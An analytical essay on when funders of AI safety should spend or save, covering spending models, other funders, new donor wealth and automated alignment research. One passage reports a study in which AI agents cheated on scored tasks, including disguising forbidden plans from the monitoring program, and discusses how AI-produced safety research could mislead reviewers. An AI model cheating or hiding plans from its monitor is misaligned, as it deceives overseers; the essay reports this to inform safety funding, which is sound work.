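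In Cook and Corlouer's alternate model, the funder has a stock of things that grow, such as skills, people and trust. She can use them up in "crunch time" to produce direct work, of which only about 37 percent is still useful two years later. With a median arrival date of 2030, she spends 5 to 10 percent of the stock a year, and with the later medians up to about 3 percent. In every case, spending peaks after the single most likely arrival date. One commenter found this so counterintuitive that he wondered whether it refuted the model.

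Waiting past the most likely date of AGI looks less strange once the dates are worked out. In a log-normal distribution the most likely date is well before the median. With the inputs Cook and Corlouer used here, it is about 2024 for a 2030 median, 2027 for a 2040 median and 2033 for a 2050 median. A funder with a 2030 median who reserved her main effort for 2024 would have prepared for a year in which AGI was still improbable. Waiting longer is worthwhile as long as the stock grows faster than the probability of arrival falls, and Cook and Corlouer assumed that it grew by 40 percent a year at first and 20 percent eventually. The commenter still had a point about the inputs, because such growth is hard to sustain and the fitted curve gives almost no chance of arrival in the first year or two. Cook and Corlouer acknowledged that giving those years more weight would raise early spending.

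### After the FTX collapse

Cook and Corlouer based their figure of 4 billion dollars on the combined wealth of donors in effective altruism, about 32.3 billion, and assumed that some 15 percent of it would go to AI risk. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, accounted for 17 billion of the total. They published on 24 October 2022, and that 17 billion was lost when FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

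The model gives a rough estimate of the loss's effect, since halving the fund lowers the discounted chance of success from 31.7 to 21.9 percent. The loss also weakens the case for the 20 percent growth rate assumed for the first years, which was based on the rise in donors' wealth from 10 billion dollars in 2015. Without Bankman-Fried's fortune, that wealth grew by only about 6 percent a year.

Slower growth has opposite effects in the two calculations. In the simple formula, a lower return makes saving less attractive, so the funder spends a larger share now. In Cook and Corlouer's model, lowering the growth rate to 5 percent makes her spend a smaller share, though still more than the fund earns. A funder who expects little growth is effectively poorer, and a poorer funder in their model saves to reach the steep part of the S-curve.

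Neither calculation allowed for the chance of losing the whole fund. Research already bought would survive such a loss but unspent money would not, so a yearly chance *h* of losing the fund adds to *q* in the simple formula. With an arrival rate of 10 percent and a return of 5 percent, a 5 percent yearly chance of loss raises the best share to spend each year from 12 to 19 percent. A funder whose wealth is mostly in one company should either sell some of that stake or spend faster.

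Forecasts have also changed. In 2022 the forecasting site Metaculus had a median of 2040 for AGI, with a quarter of the probability before 2030. Ord's median of 2038 for transformative AI is still close to the middle column of the results, but the table doesn't cover forecasts that AI will overtake top experts around 2027. At an arrival rate of 50 percent, the simple formula gives 63 to 69 percent as the share of the fund to spend each year, unless returns are extraordinary.

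Actual spending rose more slowly than the 2030 column would have required. As a share of the 4 billion dollars assumed in 2022, Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments were 4 percent in 2024 and 9 percent in 2025, and are on track for at least 25 percent in 2026. The wealth of the foundation and of new donors has changed since 2022, so these percentages are not actual spending rates. But they show that a field can absorb a sixfold increase in two years, which is some evidence against the strictest limits on how fast a funder can scale up.

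### Shares in AI companies

Cook and Corlouer assumed that the fund would grow quickly because the movement was attracting rich donors. A funder can also seek high returns by buying shares in AI companies. *If slow-takeoff AGI is somewhat likely, don't give now*, a 2019 essay, argued that shareholders would receive much of the gain from AI in a slow takeoff, so anyone who expected one should invest in AI companies, or in the whole stock market, and give the larger sum later.

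Commenters answered that share prices already reflected AI's prospects, so AI shares would be no better on average than any others. The essay's writer partly accepted this but thought that returns on the whole market might be very high in a slow takeoff.

The same dispute returned in 2026 in the comments on Dickens's model, which leaves out investment returns. Dickens usually assumes returns of 5 percent a year after inflation, which would not change his result much. One commenter suggested 50 to 100 percent a year, based on the record of hedge funds that bet on AI. The commenter also reasoned that if AI, robotics and chips make up 3 percent of the world's capital today and will become the vast majority of it, an investor in them could make about 30 times their money in roughly a decade, or about 40 percent a year. Dickens replied that shares which do very well for three to five years tend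 to do worse than the market afterwards, and that successful mutual funds tend to fall back to average. Anyone who expects the gains to continue needs to explain why other investors have not already bid up the price.

Dickens has the stronger argument about past returns. The 30-fold estimate assumes that AI takes over most of the economy within the decade, that today's investors keep the gains, and that new companies and newly issued shares do not take a large part of them.

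Even a reliable return of 50 percent a year justifies little extra saving if AI is close. A funder with η at 0.3 who knows that AI will arrive in exactly three years would spend 33 percent of the fund in the first year if her savings earned nothing, and 28 percent if they grew by 50 percent a year. With ten years to go, the same return lowers the first year's share from 10 to 4 percent. High returns are a strong reason to save only when AI is far off, but most people who expect such returns from AI shares also expect AI soon.

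Waiting also leaves less time to spend the gains. A commenter on the 2019 essay used a common definition of slow takeoff, in which the world economy doubles in four years before it first doubles in one. An investor might have twice as much money after the four years, but only a year or two to spend it on AI safety. If she has two years, the doubled fund buys 57 percent as much research as the original fund would have bought if spread evenly over all six years. If she has one year, it buys 40 percent as much as the original fund spread over five. These figures ignore the better tools and knowledge available in later years, which could reverse the comparison.

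A better argument for AI shares is *mission hedging*, which means holding assets that pay most when the problem the funder cares about gets worse. The argument holds even if AI shares do no better than others on average. They would be worth most if AI progressed quickly, and a funder who thinks money will be especially useful in that case should want more of it then. The strategy fails if fast progress leaves no time to spend the gains, or if so many other people become both rich from AI and worried about it that her money adds little. It also makes the fund depend on a few companies, much as part of the movement's wealth once depended on FTX.

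A funder who holds AI shares also has to decide when to sell. Cook thought capital would most likely be useless after AGI, either because humanity would have lost control or because a good outcome would look too little like the present economy for private wealth to matter. If he is right, any gains her shares make after AGI arrives are worth nothing to her cause. She would have to sell earlier, while AI's prospects were still improving and other investors expected more gains, and without a clear warning that AGI was near, she would have to guess when.

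## How other funders change the schedule

Cook and Corlouer model a funder who controls all the money for AI safety, so she compares each extra dollar with her own spending in the same year. Returns diminish with the field's total spending, whoever pays, so a donor with $200,000 has to compare each dollar with what everyone spends. If others will spend heavily in a few years, the good projects of those years will be funded anyway, and the donor does more good by giving now. If others are spending heavily now, the donor does more good by saving.

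Her own gifts are also too small to lower the returns, which removes the reason to spread them out. Suppose the field's total spending grows at a yearly rate *G*. Ignoring obsolescence and better tools, saving beats giving now only if

$$r > q + (1-\eta)\,G$$

where *r* is the return on savings, *q* the arrival rate and η the exponent for diminishing returns. With η at 0.3 and total spending growing by 60 percent a year, savings would have to return about 39 percent a year even if AI had no chance of arriving. If other donors were running down their funds and the total fell by 20 percent a year, saving would pay at any arrival rate below about 16 percent, even with no return at all. Someone in charge of all the money would smooth out these swings, while a small donor can only put her money where the gap is.

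### A game between funders

In a comment on Cook and Corlouer's post, Philip Trammell wrote that their approach was largely on the right track for someone who can allocate the entire safety budget. He thought a funder who controls only part of it has to treat the problem as a game, because the others may respond to what she does, and games soon become intractable as the modeller adds complications. He didn't know whether a model of AI safety spending should leave out the other funders' responses or the other complications. Cook replied that he had first built the model for work on s-risks (risks of suffering on an enormous scale), which has roughly one large funder. He thought treating all safety funders as one still worked well enough, since they share a goal.

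In a small example of the game, two donors fund the same research over two periods, and each period's research output is the logarithm of their combined spending. The impatient donor has $70 million and thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI arrives before the second period, so she counts that period's research at half value. The patient donor has $50 million and is sure AI will arrive later. Savings earn no return.

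| Plan, in millions of dollars | Total now | Total later |
|---|---|---|
| Impatient donor's ideal for all $120 million | 80 | 40 |
| Patient donor's ideal for all $120 million | 60 | 60 |
| Each donor responds to the other | 70 | 50 |
| Patient donor splits his money evenly, impatient donor responds | 80 | 40 |

When each donor responds to the other, the impatient donor spends everything now and the patient donor saves everything, because he would like less early spending than there is. If he instead splits his $50 million evenly between now and later, as he would if he were the only donor, the impatient donor saves $15 million for later, and total spending in each period is exactly what she wanted.

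A small donor's timing doesn't change the totals when a much larger donor adjusts to it. If she had $100 million and he had $20 million, the totals would be $80 million and $40 million whatever he did, because she would move her own money to offset his.

Trammell (2020), in *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, argues that a donor must consider how their schedule affects the schedules of less patient funders. Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, analyses two funders who pay for one shared good. Each starts with a fixed budget, earns the same return and continuously chooses how much to give and how much to invest. They value total spending in the same way, except that one discounts the future more heavily. Each can see what the other has spent and adjust.

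In the simplest outcome the impatient funder pays for everything until some date and the patient funder pays for everything afterwards, however small the difference between their discount rates. If both had to fix their plans at the start, the switch would come at

$$t = \frac{1}{\alpha_H}\,\ln\!\left(1+\frac{B_H\,\alpha_H}{B_L\,\alpha_L}\right)$$

Here *B* is a funder's budget, and α is the share of it that the funder would spend each year if it were the only funder. The subscript *H* marks the funder with the high discount rate, and *L* marks the one with the low rate. Spending doesn't jump at the switch. If it rose suddenly, the patient funder would do better to start earlier, and if it fell suddenly, the impatient one would do better to save some money for later.

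Trammell was considering funders who differ in patience. He cites a survey of people in effective altruism in which 44 percent did not discount the future for its own sake and 10 percent did so by at least 5 percent a year. In AI safety, different forecasts can have the same effect. Suppose two funders have equal budgets, a return of 5 percent and η at 0.3, but one believes the arrival rate is 50 percent a year and the other believes it is 5 percent. Alone, they would spend 69 and 5 percent of their funds each year. With both funding, the second would wait 3.9 years before spending anything, according to the formula.

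When both can revise their plans, the impatient funder does better. She knows the other will step in whenever her money runs out, so she spends faster, and the switch comes after 2.5 years. Total spending falls by two thirds that day. Both would prefer a gentler fall, and Trammell proves they can sustain any outcome they both prefer to this one if each watches the other's spending and is ready to return to the all-or-nothing pattern when the other breaks the agreement.

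The patient funder should therefore invest everything while others pay. In an earlier version of the paper, Trammell considered the extreme possibility that patient donors should sometimes invest for centuries before giving. He also studied rules that force funders to spend, such as the requirement that American foundations pay out at least 5 percent of their assets each year. He found that for a very patient funder with a tiny share of the money, such a minimum can be almost as bad as losing the whole fund, because it makes him spend in years that others already pay for. A cap on spending never hurts the impatient funder nearly as much.

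A cap on the impatient funder's spending delays the patient funder's start. In the example, if a shortage of grantmakers kept her to 20 percent of her fund a year, the patient funder would wait 5.5 years before spending.

This advice is risky in AI safety. By the impatient funder's estimate, there is a 71 percent chance that AI arrives within the 2.5 years, before the patient funder has spent anything. In Trammell's model neither funder can be wrong in this way, because patience reflects values rather than a forecast. The model also has only two funders, fixed budgets and riskless returns. Trammell shows that the pattern still holds when the benefits come later, as with spending that lowers the risk of extinction, but only for funders who fix their plans in advance. A safer conclusion is that a donor with unusually long timelines should not copy the schedule he would want for the field as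 a whole.

### Research that others pay for

Cook and Corlouer's model leaves out research by outsiders, but they suggested two rough corrections. The first lets the stock of research grow in proportion to its size, to represent outsiders' additions. They noted that this leads to an explosion of research, which a modeller could slow by making the additions grow less than proportionally. The second raises the discount rate to reflect the chance that somebody else solves the problem and makes the funder's work redundant. In the simple spending formula, that chance adds to the arrival rate, just as the chance of losing the fund does. They called the second correction unrealistic because it treats another group's success as always coming as a surprise.

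They also proposed adding a separate term for outside research to the equation for the stock. This would omit the main interaction, because diminishing returns would still apply only to the funder's own spending, even though outsiders also take some of the best projects. They thought that a little outside research can be ignored and a lot makes the funder's schedule irrelevant, but this overlooks the wide range in between, where others spend enough to change the value of a dollar but not enough to make it worthless.

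Their test of new donors also assumes a single funder with one plan. They added a stream of money to the fund and, after preliminary experiments, doubted that it changed the recommendations much. But a donor in 2026 has to guess how other donors will spend their money.

### Safety money in 2025 and 2026

By one estimate, philanthropists will give about $1.6 billion to AI safety nonprofits in 2026, three-quarters of it from Coefficient Giving, and the total has recently grown by about 60 percent a year. In early 2025, more than half of all philanthropic AI safety money came from that foundation's main donor, and many organisations relied on it for roughly 80 percent of their budgets. The assumption of a single funder was therefore roughly right for philanthropy.

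Spending by AI companies and governments is harder to add up. Companies rarely separate safety research from other research, and some safety research, such as making a model follow instructions, is also product development. If companies spend more on this work as their models become more dangerous, donors gain most by giving early to research that companies have little reason to fund.

The largest change comes from the wealth of Anthropic's shareholders. Pollard (2026) reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that the company went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

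| Source | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million in 2025, more than $1 billion in 2026 | Commitments to AI safety |
| Other philanthropists | About $400 million in 2026 | Estimate, AI safety only |
| Anthropic's seven founders | $112 billion in total at the IPO price | Pledge of 80% of their shares, for any cause |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% of the company, $75 billion at the IPO price | Planned, for any public benefit |

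The pledges are voluntary and the founders can withdraw them, according to Dagens PS's report on the listing, *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*. Within a week of the listing, the shares had fallen below their opening price. The report cites an estimate of $156 billion for all the commitments by Anthropic and its staff. The founders' pledge and the fund alone come to $187 billion at the IPO price, so the estimate must be based on a lower valuation or a different count. Anthropic also matches some of its employees' donations. Weinberg, in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, found the cost of the company's charity in the figures it gave prospective investors.

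Much of this money will go to causes other than AI safety. Woo's *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare* describes philanthropies for neglected causes, including animal welfare, preparing for gifts from AI employees. One writer guessed that about 7 percent of Anthropic's value, counting founders, staff and outside investors, would end up paying for good AI safety work. That is $105 billion at the IPO price. The guess is the product of several uncertain fractions, but even a tenth of that amount would pay for more than six years of giving at the 2026 rate.

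The money won't arrive at once. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and new donors may put the money into donor-advised funds and leave it there. Kumar Garg, who runs a nonprofit that matches donors with scientific projects, told Pollard that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard".

### Giving before the new money arrives

A year before the listing, *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025) argued for giving early. Suppose other people will give a charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, and a donor has $200,000. Moving $100,000 from next year to this year raises the charity's income by 9 percent this year and lowers it by 1 percent next year. Under logarithmic returns, a dollar given this year does ten times as much good as one given next year. The post added that early money is especially valuable if it prepares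 organisations to use later money well.

The numbers for AI safety are less extreme. If Anthropic's shareholders put $105 billion into safety and spent 5 percent of it a year, yearly giving would rise from $1.6 billion to about $7 billion. With η at 0.3, a dollar given before the rise would be worth about 2.8 dollars given after it. If the new money has only an even chance of coming, a dollar given before would be worth about 1.5 dollars given after. In that case, a donor would need a return of nearly 50 percent over the whole wait to prefer saving, even ignoring the chance that AI arrives first.

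Some readers of the post doubted that the money would come. One put the chance that Anthropic would never go public at 50%, because it might fail, build AGI first or be hit by a catastrophe. Anthropic has since gone public, but it is still unclear how much its shareholders will give. Another reader observed that few people under 40 have given away millions soon after a windfall.

The most damaging precedent is the FTX Future Fund. One forum commenter recalled that many people left their jobs to start safety organisations when its money appeared, and a few months later had to compete for the amount of funding that existed before. This is an argument against taking on costs that only the new donors could cover. It is a weaker argument against giving early, because an early gift still pays for research if the new donors never appear, and the donor loses only the return she would have earned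 by saving the money.

Another reply was that the large funders should already have moved money towards the years in which it does most good. If they had done so perfectly, a small donor's timing would make no difference, as in the example with $100 million and $20 million. But Coefficient Giving has said that it spent too slowly on technical safety in 2024, partly because it struggled to hire senior staff. Its technical safety team then tripled in size and raised its yearly grants from $40 million to $140 million. One of its grantmakers reported that the good done per dollar stayed about the same, which suggests that a shortage of grantmakers had limited spending more than a shortage of good projects had.

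Limited capacity is therefore a reason to be careful about what early money buys. By one count, only 30 to 60 people in the world seriously evaluate AI safety grants. Giving them another $10 million to allocate may do little this year, while spending it on training grantmakers or starting organisations could make later spending more valuable. If early spending makes a later year's $7 billion 1 percent more effective, that is worth as much as adding about $235 million to that year's budget, again with η at 0.3. Cook and Corlouer considered a version of their model in which raising spending slowly gives better returns than raising it quickly, but left it out because it would have made the model harder to use and perhaps to solve.

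The case for spending quickly also depends on what the donor wants to fund. A reader of the post pointed out that the listing probably won't help groups that campaign for a pause in AI development, whereas interpretability research can expect a lot of new money. Large foundations also face legal limits on funding lobbying, which individual donors can support more freely. Coefficient Giving has estimated that the opportunities it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar it spends on AI safety, because it is badly placed to fund them itself. If new donors will avoid these groups too, *G* is close to zero for them, and their supporters again only need to compare the return on savings with the arrival rate.

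## Waiting for AI systems that can do the research

A donor who saves money gains more than interest if research gets cheaper in the meantime. AI agents can now write the code for many machine-learning experiments, run them and fix what breaks, so a dollar spent on such work next year may buy much more than a dollar spent today. Tool growth, *g*, measures that gain. Like the return on savings, *r*, it strengthens the case for waiting, while the arrival rate, *q*, weighs against it.

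### The rule with tool growth

A dollar saved for *t* years and then spent on research is worth

$$e^{(r+g-q)t}$$

times as much as a dollar spent now, so saving pays while *r* + *g* exceeds *q*. If the cost of a research task halves each year, *g* is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. The table gives the value of a dollar saved for one year at a 7 percent return.

| Arrival rate (*q*) | Tools never improve | Costs fall by a fifth each year (*g* = 0.22) | Costs halve each year (*g* = 0.69) |
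|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.02 | 1.28 | 2.04 |
| 20% | 0.88 | 1.10 | 1.76 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.81 | 1.30 |
| 92% | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.85 |

With costs halving, the rule favours spending at once only if *q* is above 76 percent, which means at least a 53 percent chance that AI arrives within the year. Among the forecasts of late 2026, only the upper end of the range from Lifland and colleagues is that high. Taken literally, the rule implies that nearly everyone else should wait for as long as costs keep halving.

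Spending quickly has diminishing returns, which prevents that. Suppose a funder knows that AI will arrive in exactly three years, earns no interest, and can buy twice as many research tasks per dollar each year as the year before. Each year's progress is the number of tasks she buys that year, raised to the power 0.3.

| Schedule | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Research (best schedule = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
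| Everything at once | 100% | 0% | 0% | 37 |
| Even split | 33% | 33% | 33% | 99 |
| Best schedule | 24% | 32% | 44% | 100 |
| Everything in the last year | 0% | 0% | 100% | 56 |

She still spends about a quarter of her money in the first year, when a task costs four times as much as it will in the third. If she waits and spends everything in the third year, she loses 44 percent of the research she could have funded. Splitting the money evenly loses less than 1 percent, so over three years a funder who doesn't know *g* can do that and lose very little.

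If she doesn't know the arrival date, tool growth enters the formula for the share of the remaining fund to spend each year:

$$\frac{x}{M} = \frac{q - \eta(r+g)}{1-\eta}$$

With η at 0.3, a return of 7 percent and costs that halve each year, the share at a *q* of 50 percent drops from 68 to 39 percent. At a *q* of 20 percent it drops below zero, which means saving everything. This happens only because the formula assumes that costs keep halving forever. If they halve for three years and then stop falling, the best schedule is to spend 13 percent of the fund in the first year, compared with 23 percent without any tool growth.

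### Claims about how much better later work will be

The strongest claims go well beyond a yearly halving. In a forum debate about whether slowing AI down helps, one commenter thought most of the safety community's present work was at least ten times less valuable than work done close to the catastrophe, but conceded the average gap was smaller. If costs alone explained a tenfold gap, *g* would be 0.77 if the catastrophe were three years away and 0.23 if it were ten years away. At a *q* of 50 percent and a 7 percent return, saving would be worthwhile in the three-year case but not in the ten-year case.

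The commenter gave two reasons, that safety research becomes much more useful as the danger approaches and that investment in it rises. Only the first is a reason for a funder to save, because heavy spending by others makes each dollar she spends less useful.

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, makes a related case in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He writes that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment.

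Amodei's argument is about what researchers study, not about cheaper labour. It implies that holding back in 2023 was right for much alignment work, but that work needing a model capable of deception no longer has to wait. A funder who accepts the argument should spend more now. Amodei has an obvious interest in the view that powerful models had to be built before they could be made safe, although he uses it to argue for slowing down his own company's main activity.

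He gave no figure for the gain. As *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* points out, nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes, so nobody knows *g* either. The best available evidence is only about which parts of the research AI agents can already do.

### Agents on problems with a score

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave agents ten known faults to fix. These included deception, compliance with disguised harmful requests, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how success is measured). For each fault, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip,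 received a score and tried again.

The score came from three to five public tests for that fault. The agents never saw the test questions, and a separate program threw out any method that significantly worsened the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. The researchers kept one more test hidden. On the tests used for scoring, the winning methods closed between 26 percent (sycophancy) and 96 percent (reward hacking) of the gap between the original model and a perfect score. The top method beat the original model on the hidden test for all ten faults, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

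For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in technical AI safety had up to eight hours each to design a method for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. At about $4 an hour for an agent and $150 for a researcher, five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $130, and one human idea cost up to $1,200. The agents' figure leaves out the chips, the survey of earlier work and the labour of building the tests.

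Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so it includes some luck, while the people had one attempt and could not revise it. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both improved the score and passed the check on the model's other abilities. On the other four, the agents needed 8.6 hours on average.

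Thirty runs that started from a human idea did about as well as thirty that didn't, so the researchers' advice on method made no measurable difference. But people had chosen the faults and the tests, and the agents relied heavily on published human research. On sycophancy, 98 percent of the proposed methods followed an approach from a 2023 paper. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey, the share of the gap closed fell from 29 to 21 percent, though they ran each condition only once.

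Chen and colleagues also ran a test closer to what a developer would need in the late window. They asked Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly weaker model, to improve an early version of Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet received most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data. Training on the best set closed 65 percent of the gap on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full process. The audit covered only the faults Sonnet 5 worked on, so the result doesn't show that the two versions are about equally safe in general.

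Earlier work from Anthropic's fellowship programme suggests the same. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built an agent that repairs specified safety failures with little human help. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported that agents outperformed people on a single open problem, how to train a strong model when only a weaker one can supervise it. All three studies cover tasks where a computer can score each attempt. The paper by Chen and colleagues also has a version with a narrower title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), and they warn in both versions that the results may not carry over to open-ended research.

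### Agents on open questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested the same model, Opus 4.8, on research that has no score. They gave it the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One paper studied the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt, and the other studied how to detect when data in tables no longer resemble what a model learned from. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, chips for experiments, and access to the open web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded its work as conference reviewers would.

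They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. But the agent did the engineering without human help, apart from one bug in the software that ran it. It reviewed the literature, repaired its computing environment and ran hundreds of experiments. Before seeing any results, nine of eleven colleagues had predicted that it would get stuck in errors it couldn't resolve. The group's median estimate was a 30 percent chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance.

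The agent lacked judgment about the research. It began with reasonable hypotheses, similar to the original researchers', but dropped them after small, weak experiments. In the personas run, it planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In both runs, it gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours and never seriously changed course afterwards. It also finished with more than half of its model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all of the same failures recurred.

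Opus 4.8 did well in one study and badly in the other, so the type of task probably explains more of the difference than the model's capability. But two questions are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. On present evidence, *g* for open-ended work is hard to distinguish from zero for anything except the engineering. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, and a better result would raise that estimate.

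### Whether people can check the results

The main objection to waiting is that AI research can't replace earlier human work if nobody can check it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that handing alignment research to agents could produce convincing but catastrophically wrong safety assessments, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Much of the research consists of what they call fuzzy tasks, which lack a clear test of success. The people judging this work can miss errors, and a developer might then release a misaligned system believing it was safe.

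*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the same institute's alignment team, adds that some tasks are unsafe to verify. Researchers usually learn by trying something and observing the outcome, but they cannot safely test whether a powerful system would seize control by giving it a real opportunity to do so. A comment on the essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* contrasts alignment work with capabilities work, where a company can see from its revenue whether its models have become more useful and can recover from a failed attempt.

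People who expect to rely on research done by AI systems reply that checking research is easier than producing it. A referee can find a flaw in an argument that took months to write, and a mathematician can follow a proof she would never have found. Joe Carlsmith is similarly optimistic about much empirical alignment research, because he thinks it resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating.

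The case studies by Kirgis and colleagues give the reply some support. Experts graded the papers in days, compared with the months the original research had taken, and easily saw that the papers were poor. But they could judge so well because they had spent those months on the same question. Automated reviewers did less well than it first appears. The agent's own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. It noticed many of the same flaws as the experts but listed them beside trivial ones, so the agent just added caveats. Since both papers deserved rejection, we can't tell whether the reviewer would have accepted a good one.

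Checking also has to catch cheating. Chen and colleagues scanned 1,601 attempts and confirmed cheating in 39, or 2.4 percent. Most of these resubmitted the same method, hoping for a lucky score, and some tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the program that approved it. None of the cheating ended up in a reported result. However, the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and the 39 include only the cases the monitor caught.

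Even where checking works, it limits the gain from waiting. Suppose checking makes up a fifth of the cost of a piece of research and its cost stays fixed because people have to do it, while the rest of the cost halves every year. The total then falls to 60 percent of its present level after one year, 40 percent after two, 30 percent after three and 25 percent after four. The yearly *g* is 0.51, then 0.41, 0.29 and 0.18. At a 7 percent return, the simple rule favours waiting only one year if *q* is 50 percent, and four years if *q* is 20 percent.

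In safety research, undetected errors do more harm than a low success rate. Suppose a sound result adds one unit of safety, and a misleading one that passes review removes *L* units because people rely on it. If 5 percent of accepted results are misleading, the research improves safety on balance only if *L* is below 19. *L* could easily be higher than that for a false assurance that a dangerous system is safe, but probably not for a mistaken claim about one training method.

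So the reply that checking is easier holds up well for measurable faults but poorly for the judgments on which a decision to release a powerful system would depend. It is also a reason to spend early on checking. Unless somebody develops the tests and trains the reviewers before agents produce research in bulk, the research will sit unread or developers will trust it without reading it.

### Which tasks can wait

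A planner can sort present work by asking whether a cheaper or more capable agent would remove the obstacle to it.

| Task | Can it wait? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments with an agreed score | Yes | Agents already do them cheaply |
| Research software, replications, literature reviews | Usually | Agents completed this work in both case studies |
| Choosing problems and building tests | No | Agents need a target, and they choose poorly |
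| Ways to check AI-produced research | No | They must exist before anyone relies on that research |
| Experiments that run for months | No | Cheaper labour doesn't shorten them |
| Training people, building institutions | No | Both take years to become useful |

The first two rows change what a researcher should do this year. One safety researcher proposed at the end of 2024 that many projects were better left as written plans until an agent could carry them out. For any larger project, the researcher suggested writing down why it has to happen this year and not in two years, when it would take a quarter of the engineering. Applying this thinking to five papers from 2024, the researcher judged about half to be badly timed. A competition on attacking and defending chatbots had taken a great deal of engineering and depended on models that were soon out of date. A paper on a security weakness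 in a commercial model was well timed, because the warning was useful only while the weakness existed.

A third paper from that list shows why it can be a mistake to put off engineering work. It found that a single direction in a model's internal activity largely controls whether the model refuses a request. The researcher judged it well timed because others built on it, and in 2026 the agents in the study by Chen and colleagues used its technique in their methods against disguised harmful requests. Research that others can build on is worth doing early, even if an agent could later do it in an afternoon.

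Choosing problems is the hardest early work to defend, because the earlier people choose, the more likely they are to choose wrongly. But an agent that works by improving a score can't fix a fault that no score measures, which Chen and colleagues name as a weakness of their approach. Some faults have no test because they are new in frontier models, and others because they seemed too minor in weaker models. Building a test also takes little work compared with the research agents can then do with it, so people can build several and discard the ones that turn out not to matter.

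Cheap labour does little to speed up slow experiments. At half an hour per attempt, 150 attempts spread over five chips take 15 hours. If the fault appeared only after an agent had worked for five days, the same work would take 150 days. Chen and colleagues expect many of the harder faults to be of this kind, and fear that progress on alignment will therefore fall behind progress on capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. More chips would help, except where one attempt has to wait for the result of another.

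Training people and building institutions can't wait, even if agents are expected to do most of the research. The experts who recognised the flaws in the agent's papers had learned to do so by working on the problem themselves, and a field that leaves all its routine work to agents may train fewer such people. Forethought gives the example of an AI safety community in China, which would take a long time to build and matters most if AI arrives late. A funder who waits for better tools before supporting it would be delaying work that those tools can't speed up.

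How much deferred work agents can finish also depends on how long the late window lasts. One reader of the 2024 proposal took it as a case for spending the present years preparing for a final sprint just before AI becomes too strong to control. The reader worried that the field might misjudge the moment and miss it without noticing. That risk is greatest for work agents will be able to do last, such as judging open questions about systems more capable than themselves, because agents good enough to help with it may already be close to dangerous.

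## How takeoff speed moves the schedule

A funder who saves money for a final sprint is relying on takeoff to last long enough for her to use it. In a two-year takeoff she could fund new teams and let AI agents work through many rounds of experiments, but in a three-month takeoff she might still be arranging her first grants when it ended. How much she should save therefore depends on both when takeoff begins and how long it lasts.

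### A model with two windows

Cook and Corlouer did not model takeoff itself. They suggested that anyone who expects a slow takeoff with capable AI tools available could represent it as a fire alarm during which research has high returns. The model below is a simpler illustration that uses their notation and is not one of their results.

Divide the time left into an early window and a late window, and ignore interest, obsolescence and doubt about the date. Someone who spends a sum *B* evenly over *W* years spends *B*/*W* a year, which produces

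$$R = W\left(\frac{B}{W}\right)^{\eta} = W^{1-\eta}B^{\eta}$$

units of research. If late work is *m* times as productive as early work, the two windows (*E* for early, *L* for late) together yield

$$R = W_E^{1-\eta}B_E^{\eta} + m\,W_L^{1-\eta}B_L^{\eta}$$

The best split is the one at which the last dollar buys equally much research in both windows. That condition fixes the ratio between the two yearly spending rates, *x*:

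$$x_E^{\eta-1} = m\,x_L^{\eta-1} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{x_L}{x_E} = m^{\frac{1}{1-\eta}}$$

With η at 0.3 and *m* at 5, she should spend about ten times as fast in the late window as in the early one, however long the late window is. The length of the late window determines how much money she spends in it. The table assumes that the early window lasts four years.

| Length of late window | Share of the fund to save for it | Share if she recognises the window only half the time |
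|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 83% | 65% |
| 6 months | 55% | 32% |
| 3 months | 38% | 19% |

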